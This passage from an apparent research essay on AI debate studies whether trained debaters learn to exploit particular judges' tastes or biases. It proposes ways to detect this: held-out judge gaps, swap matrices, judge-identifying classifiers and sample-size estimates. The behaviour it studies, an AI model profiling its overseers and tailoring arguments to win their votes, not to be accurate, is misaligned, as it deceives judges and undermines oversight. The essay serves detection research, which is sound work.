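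A debater might detect a judge's misconception about supersonic aircraft from the judge's questions in a single debate, without recognizing the judge or having a record of earlier debates. But that misconception would do little to predict the same judge's views on quantum computers, whereas a liking for technical vocabulary could affect debates on both topics. Keeping the same pool of judges would therefore help debaters exploit beliefs mainly when topics recur. A debate can also change a judge's beliefs, which would make an old record misleading.

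Using several judges at once limits both kinds of adaptation, because a debater must make one argument to people with different views. In the human experiments, the accuracy of the judges' combined independent votes rose from 43.1 percent before debate to 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The benefit depends on judges making different mistakes. When a panel consisted of copies of one language model, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if the copies share their biases.

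### Which ingredients each experiment had

None of these studies combined trained debaters, human judges who each judged repeatedly, and a cue to who was judging. The next table shows which of these each study included. Where a single model judged everything, the debaters met the same judge repeatedly but had no other judge to distinguish it from. The human studies had many judges with different views, but each person judged only one debate, and the debaters did not learn from the verdict. The chatbot that gave harmful advice only to certain users was trained and had a cue about the user, but it had no opponent and did not meet the same individuals again.

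| Study | Debaters trained on verdicts | Human judges | Returning judges | Visible cue to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | No | One model judge | None needed |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | One model judge | None needed |
| Wells and colleagues | Yes | No | One model judge | None needed |
| Wang | A solver with no opponent | No | One model judge per run | None needed |
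| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | No, scripted styles | Yes | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Yes, and model judges | No | No, beliefs hidden |

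## How to measure whether a debater has fitted particular judges

A debater that wins 60 percent of its debates may argue well, or it may have learned what its judges like. Researchers who train game-playing agents face a similar problem, because an agent that always trains with the same partners may play well only with them. Their tests apply to debate with a few changes.

### Playing with strangers

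Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in simple video games. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, then let the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. They called the resulting table of average scores a joint policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal contains pairs that trained together, and the other cells contain pairs of strangers. If *D̄* is the average score on the diagonal and *Ō* the average elsewhere, the share of reward that players lose with a stranger is

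$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

In laser tag, players score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, familiar pairs scored a combined 30.4 points per episode and strangers scored 20.0, a loss of 34 percent. On the largest map, where players could see less of the action, scores fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72 percent. The same players made up both the familiar pairs and the pairs of strangers, so a difference in skill can't explain the drop. In a game about collecting apples, where players hardly need to respond to each other, the loss was only 0.3 percent.

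Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against mixtures of policies instead of a single partner. The loss fell to 5.5 percent on the smallest map and 15 percent on the largest. Familiar pairs scored about 7 percent less than before, a small drop compared with the improvement for unfamiliar pairs. The mixtures came from several levels of training, and most of the benefit on the largest map came early, with losses of 25 percent after three levels, 16 percent after five and 15 percent after ten.

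*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents with human partners in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded people playing together, divided the 12 to 17 usable recordings into two sets, and trained a separate model to imitate the players in each set. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other for testing, much as OpenAI held out groups of labelers when it tested its reward models.

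Agents that had trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with the held-out imitation. Agents that had trained with the other imitation scored much better with it. To check that the held-out partner wasn't just a bad player, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it to estimate the highest possible score. The self-trained agents scored well below that. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, and they stood waiting beside it while their partner filled the other one.

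Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The differences were smaller than in simulation, but the type of agent had a significant effect (*F*(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < 0.01). The agent trained with an imitation of people beat the self-trained agent (*p* = 0.01). However, they had discarded 41 recordings, many because the person was obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With those recordings restored, the *p*-value was 0.06. Researchers running a similar study of debate should decide which verdicts to exclude before they see the results.

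Carroll and colleagues argue that unfamiliar people cause less trouble in competitive games than in cooperative ones, because a player who has prepared for the best possible opponent only gains when a real one makes a mistake. This reasoning applies to a debater's unfamiliar opponents but not to unfamiliar judges. A debater that fills its case with statistics loses if the new judge doesn't care for them, just as a cook in a cooperative game loses time when a partner uses the wrong pot.

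Training with many partners helps only if they differ in relevant ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent in the cooking game *Overcooked* whose training partners had all learned to make onion soup. It ruined the plans of a person who disliked onions and cooked only with tomatoes. A debater trained with judges who all like technical prose would be similarly unprepared for other judges, however many it trained with. Researchers still test agents with both separately trained agents and imitations of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with both in the original five kitchens.

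### Working out who the partner is

These tests show whether an agent depends on familiar partners, but not whether it adapts to each one. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptation in the same cooking game. Each partner was fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup, and the agent decided which job the partner did. Nobody told the agent how fast its partner was, and the only reward was for soup.

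The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work, even with partners it had not encountered in training. When partners switched abilities halfway through an episode, the agent reassigned them.

Some agents could not see their partner. They observed only their own position, the square they stood on, what they were holding, and the reward. After training with partners of varied competence, they delivered an average of 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. An agent can therefore adapt to a partner from the effects of that partner's actions. A debater with a silent judge has much less information to adapt from, because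 it sees no results during the debate.

Agents stored less information about their partners when they could not choose the partner's job. This fits the earlier point that recognizing a judge helps a debater only if the best argument depends on the judge. But even agents trained with one partner stored some information about new partners' speeds, so finding such information in a model's memory does not prove that the model uses it.

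In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents that followed randomly chosen fixed rules for responding to the previous round. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced. When tested against particular fixed rules, they worked out how the opponent behaved and moved toward the best response within a single game.

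Learning agents came to cooperate with one another when they weren't told the opponent's identity or rule, but ended up defecting when the researchers supplied this information at the start. An experiment on debate should therefore test debaters with the cues they would really have, such as a judge's comments, and not assume that the judge's name would have the same effect.

Some recent systems prompt language models to profile the other players. *EpiAgent* (2026) includes a prompt for classifying an opponent from past interactions, for example as "aggressive" or "conservative", and using that belief to plan the next move. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) has models rate their partners' traits from 1 to 7 after each interaction and keep the ratings for later. Because both methods rely on instructions, they don't show that a debater would profile judges unprompted,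 but they do show that a developer could easily add a memory for storing such profiles.

### Comparing training judges with new ones

The simplest measure for debate is the held-out gap:

$$G = W_{\text{train}} - W_{\text{held-out}}$$

Each *W* is the debater's win rate against the same opponent, as decided by either the training judges or the held-out judges. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debater should argue both sides of every question, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does when it calculates win rates.

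A gap could also arise because the two pools of judges differ. Careless judges vote more randomly, which pulls a good debater's win rate toward 50 percent. Researchers can correct for this with the method Lanctot and colleagues used. They would train one debater with pool A and another with pool B, then test both debaters before both pools. Suppose the debater from pool A wins 62 percent before pool A and 55 percent before pool B, a gap of 7 points. If the debater from pool B wins 57 percent before pool B and 60 percent before pool A, then debaters average 59.5 percent with familiar judges and 57.5 percent with unfamiliar ones. Familiarity accounts for 2 of the 7 points, and differences between the pools account for the other 5.

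*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests trained debaters before a held-out judge. The training judge was GPT-4 Turbo tuned on human verdicts, and the held-out judge was an ordinary GPT-4o. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The researchers suggest that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the models without an opponent learned habits that worked on one particular judge.

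This is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a gap. If every version of a debater had a win rate exactly 10 points lower with the new judge, the correlation would still be perfect. The debaters' win rates also ranged from 31 to 67 percent during training, while those of the models without an opponent ranged from 36 to about 50 percent. A wider range raises a correlation when the noise is the same. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses.

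Comparing debaters' rankings across judges can also miss fitting to particular judges. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven model judges put four debaters in the same order, but a debater could lose several points with a new judge and keep its place.

The size of the gain under each judge is more informative. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes how developers used scores from language-model judges to improve a research agent's prompts. On 12 held-out tasks, the agent's score rose by 0.069 under those judges and by 0.129 under a judge from a different company. Fitting to the original judges would tend to produce a larger gain under them than under the other judge, but 12 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

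### Giving one judge's arguments to another

A held-out gap does not reveal whether the debater has one style for the whole pool or a different style for each judge. A swap matrix can separate these cases. The debater writes arguments with cues that point to judge *i*, such as notes on that judge's past verdicts, and judge *j* reads them. The entry *M_ij* is the debater's win rate in those debates. With *m* judges, the swap gap is the average on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere:

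$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} M_{jj} \;-\; \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} M_{ij}$$

In Lanctot and colleagues' matrix, each row is a different policy. Here, every row is the same policy with different cues.

Imagine two debaters that trained with the same three judges. Debater A wins 60 percent in all nine cells, so it makes no difference whose arguments a judge reads. Before held-out judges, it wins 54 percent. Debater B has the following win rates:

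| Debater B's arguments | Read by judge 1 | Read by judge 2 | Read by judge 3 | Read by held-out judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for judge 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Written for judge 2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Written for judge 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Debater A has a swap gap of zero and a held-out gap of 6 points, which is the pattern of pool fitting. Debater B has a swap gap of 15 points, because its arguments work only on the judge it wrote them for. Its held-out gap is also 15 points, so the held-out test alone would make debater B look like a worse case of debater A's problem. Replacing the judges with a larger, more varied pool might fix debater A, but fixing debater B would also require removing the cues it uses to identify its judge.

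High win rates off the matrix's diagonal would suggest that the debater had learned to recognize a type of judge rather than an individual. Suppose judges 1 and 2 belong to one of the two camps from the earlier example and judge 3 belongs to the other. A debater that matched its style to the camp would win 65 percent of the time when judge 1 read arguments written for judge 2, or the reverse, but only 45 percent when a judge read arguments written for the other camp.

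Researchers need to measure transfer between each pair of judges in both directions. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned for a lenient judge transferred better to a strict one than the reverse. For one model, the gains were 7.2 points from lenient to strict and 2.3 points from strict to lenient, and all four models tested showed the same asymmetry. One possible reason is that a lenient judge's scores are already high and have less room to rise.

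Judges should read every debate fresh, including those on the diagonal. If judge 1 decided a debate live and judge 2 later read only the transcript, their verdicts could differ because of the format. It is simpler to have the debater write all its arguments first and then assign them to readers at random.

### Guessing the judge from the debater's words

A classifier can detect adaptation without more verdicts. It receives only the debater's words, with the judge's and opponent's removed, and predicts which judge the debater was facing. With three equally common judges, it would be right a third of the time by chance, so higher accuracy would suggest adaptation. Unlike the classifiers that recognized annotators from their own writing, this one tries to identify the judge from the debater's writing.

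To check that the result isn't due to chance, researchers can shuffle the judges' names and retrain the classifier, much as Mon-Williams and colleagues compared theirs with one trained on random data. Researchers should also run the classifier on the debater as it was before training. The debater might already have repeated a judge's favorite words, which would let the classifier identify the judge even though the debater hadn't learned those words from verdicts.

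The classifier's accuracy puts a limit on the swap gap. Suppose debater B writes half its arguments for judge 1 and half for judge 2, and judge 1 reads them all. Someone who guesses that an argument was meant for judge 1 whenever judge 1 votes for it will be right 66 percent of the time for arguments meant for judge 1, and 49 percent for the others. That is 57.5 percent overall, so the best possible classifier for these two judges must do at least as well, provided it sees the question and the opponent has no cues. In general, if its accuracy is *a*,

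$$S \le 2a - 1$$

If the best possible classifier were right only 52 percent of the time, the swap gap between two judges could be at most 4 points. A real classifier may miss something, so low accuracy is reassuring only if the classifier is strong. High accuracy doesn't prove that the swap gap is large, because the debater may change its wording in ways that don't affect the verdict.

The next table shows what each measure should find, apart from random error. It assumes that held-out judges supply their own cues.

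| What the debater has learned | Held-out gap | Swap gap | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias that nearly all judges share | Near zero | Near zero | Chance |
| The average taste of the training pool | Positive | Near zero | Chance |
| Each training judge's own taste | Positive | Positive | Above chance |
| The tastes of recognizable types of judge | Near zero if new judges are of the same types | Positive between types | Above chance |
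| To repeat a judge's wording, with no effect on verdicts | Near zero | Near zero | Above chance |

A debater that exploits a bias the judges share gets the same results as one that argues well. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing the judges' decisions with correct answers, as Kenton and colleagues did on mathematics problems.

### Opponents, questions and judges who speak

Researchers often train debaters through self-play, in which one policy argues both sides. The policy's average win rate is then 50 percent with any judges, however closely it has fitted the pool, so the win rate is useless as a measure of fitting. The held-out gap is zero, and every cell of the swap matrix contains 50 percent. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the two sides' rewards always averaged one half before penalties for length or format, even when the critic won almost every debate.

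The debater therefore needs a fixed opponent that receives no cues about the judge. An earlier version of the debater is convenient, but if it trained with the same judges, it will have learned some of the same habits, and the measured gap will be too small. The version from before training avoids this but may be too weak. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, the fully trained debater beat the version it started from 82.5 percent of the time. An advantage of 0.3 points in log-odds would raise a win rate of 50 percent by about 7 points, but a win rate of 82.5 percent by only about 4. A separately trained opponent of similar strength would be better.

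Researchers should also assign judges to questions at random. If judge 1 handled all the medical questions, a classifier could identify that judge from the word "dose", even if the debater did not tailor its arguments to the judge. The swap matrix would also be misleading, because the arguments written for judge 1 would all be about medicine, and judge 1 might respond to them differently because they had more experience with the subject.

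Swapping judges is harder when the judge spoke during the debate. Suppose judge 1 asks for the source of a statistic and the debater supplies it, but judge 2 wanted to know something else. The debater may do worse with judge 2 just because it answered judge 1's question. One solution is to give the debater comments from judge 1's earlier debates as a cue, then run the test debate without questions. If live questions are essential, researchers could measure how much an untrained debater loses from the same swap and subtract that from the trained debater's swap gap. This correction is rough, because a better debater may also answer questions better.

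Judges may also learn from repeated judging. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people playing a cooking game came to anticipate their partner's habits within a single game. Similarly, a judge who has seen hundreds of debates may have learned to discount a debater's tricks, while a new judge still falls for them. The held-out gap could then be small or even negative although the debater had fitted its training judges. Letting the new judges practice on debates from other models would make the two groups more alike, but the new judges still wouldn't know this debater's habits, and teaching them those habits would make them familiar with the debater.

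### How many verdicts it takes

Small gaps require many verdicts. To compare win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from two groups of independent verdicts, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 4-point difference near 50 percent, the formula gives about 2,450 verdicts per group. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each debate, the two groups together would take more than 800 hours.

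Detecting larger effects takes far fewer verdicts. Debater A's 6-point held-out gap would take about 1,060 verdicts per group, and debater B's 15-point swap gap about 165. By comparison, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports an 85 percent win rate from 20 debates, then has three model judges score the same transcripts. That win rate has a standard error of about 8 points, so the test could detect only a very large difference between judges.

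The formula treats every verdict as independent, but verdicts from the same judge tend to be alike. If each judge supplies *k* verdicts and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from one judge, the total must grow by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Suppose the debater's true win rate varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 5 points. Near 50 percent, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.01. If each judge decides 50 debates, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 3,650 verdicts from 73 judges per group, instead of 2,450 verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts from each judge, the comparison would need about 25 judges per group, so a developer with ten training judges could not reach the required precision.

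Having each judge read several kinds of debate reduces the problem. In the comparison of pools A and B, every judge assesses both debaters, so a judge's general tendency to favor the better debater largely cancels out. The swap matrix shares this advantage because each judge reads arguments written for every judge in the pool. Judges will still differ in how strongly they respond to arguments written for them, so with only three judges, a clear swap gap would show that the debater had targeted those three but would reveal little about the size of the gap with another pool.
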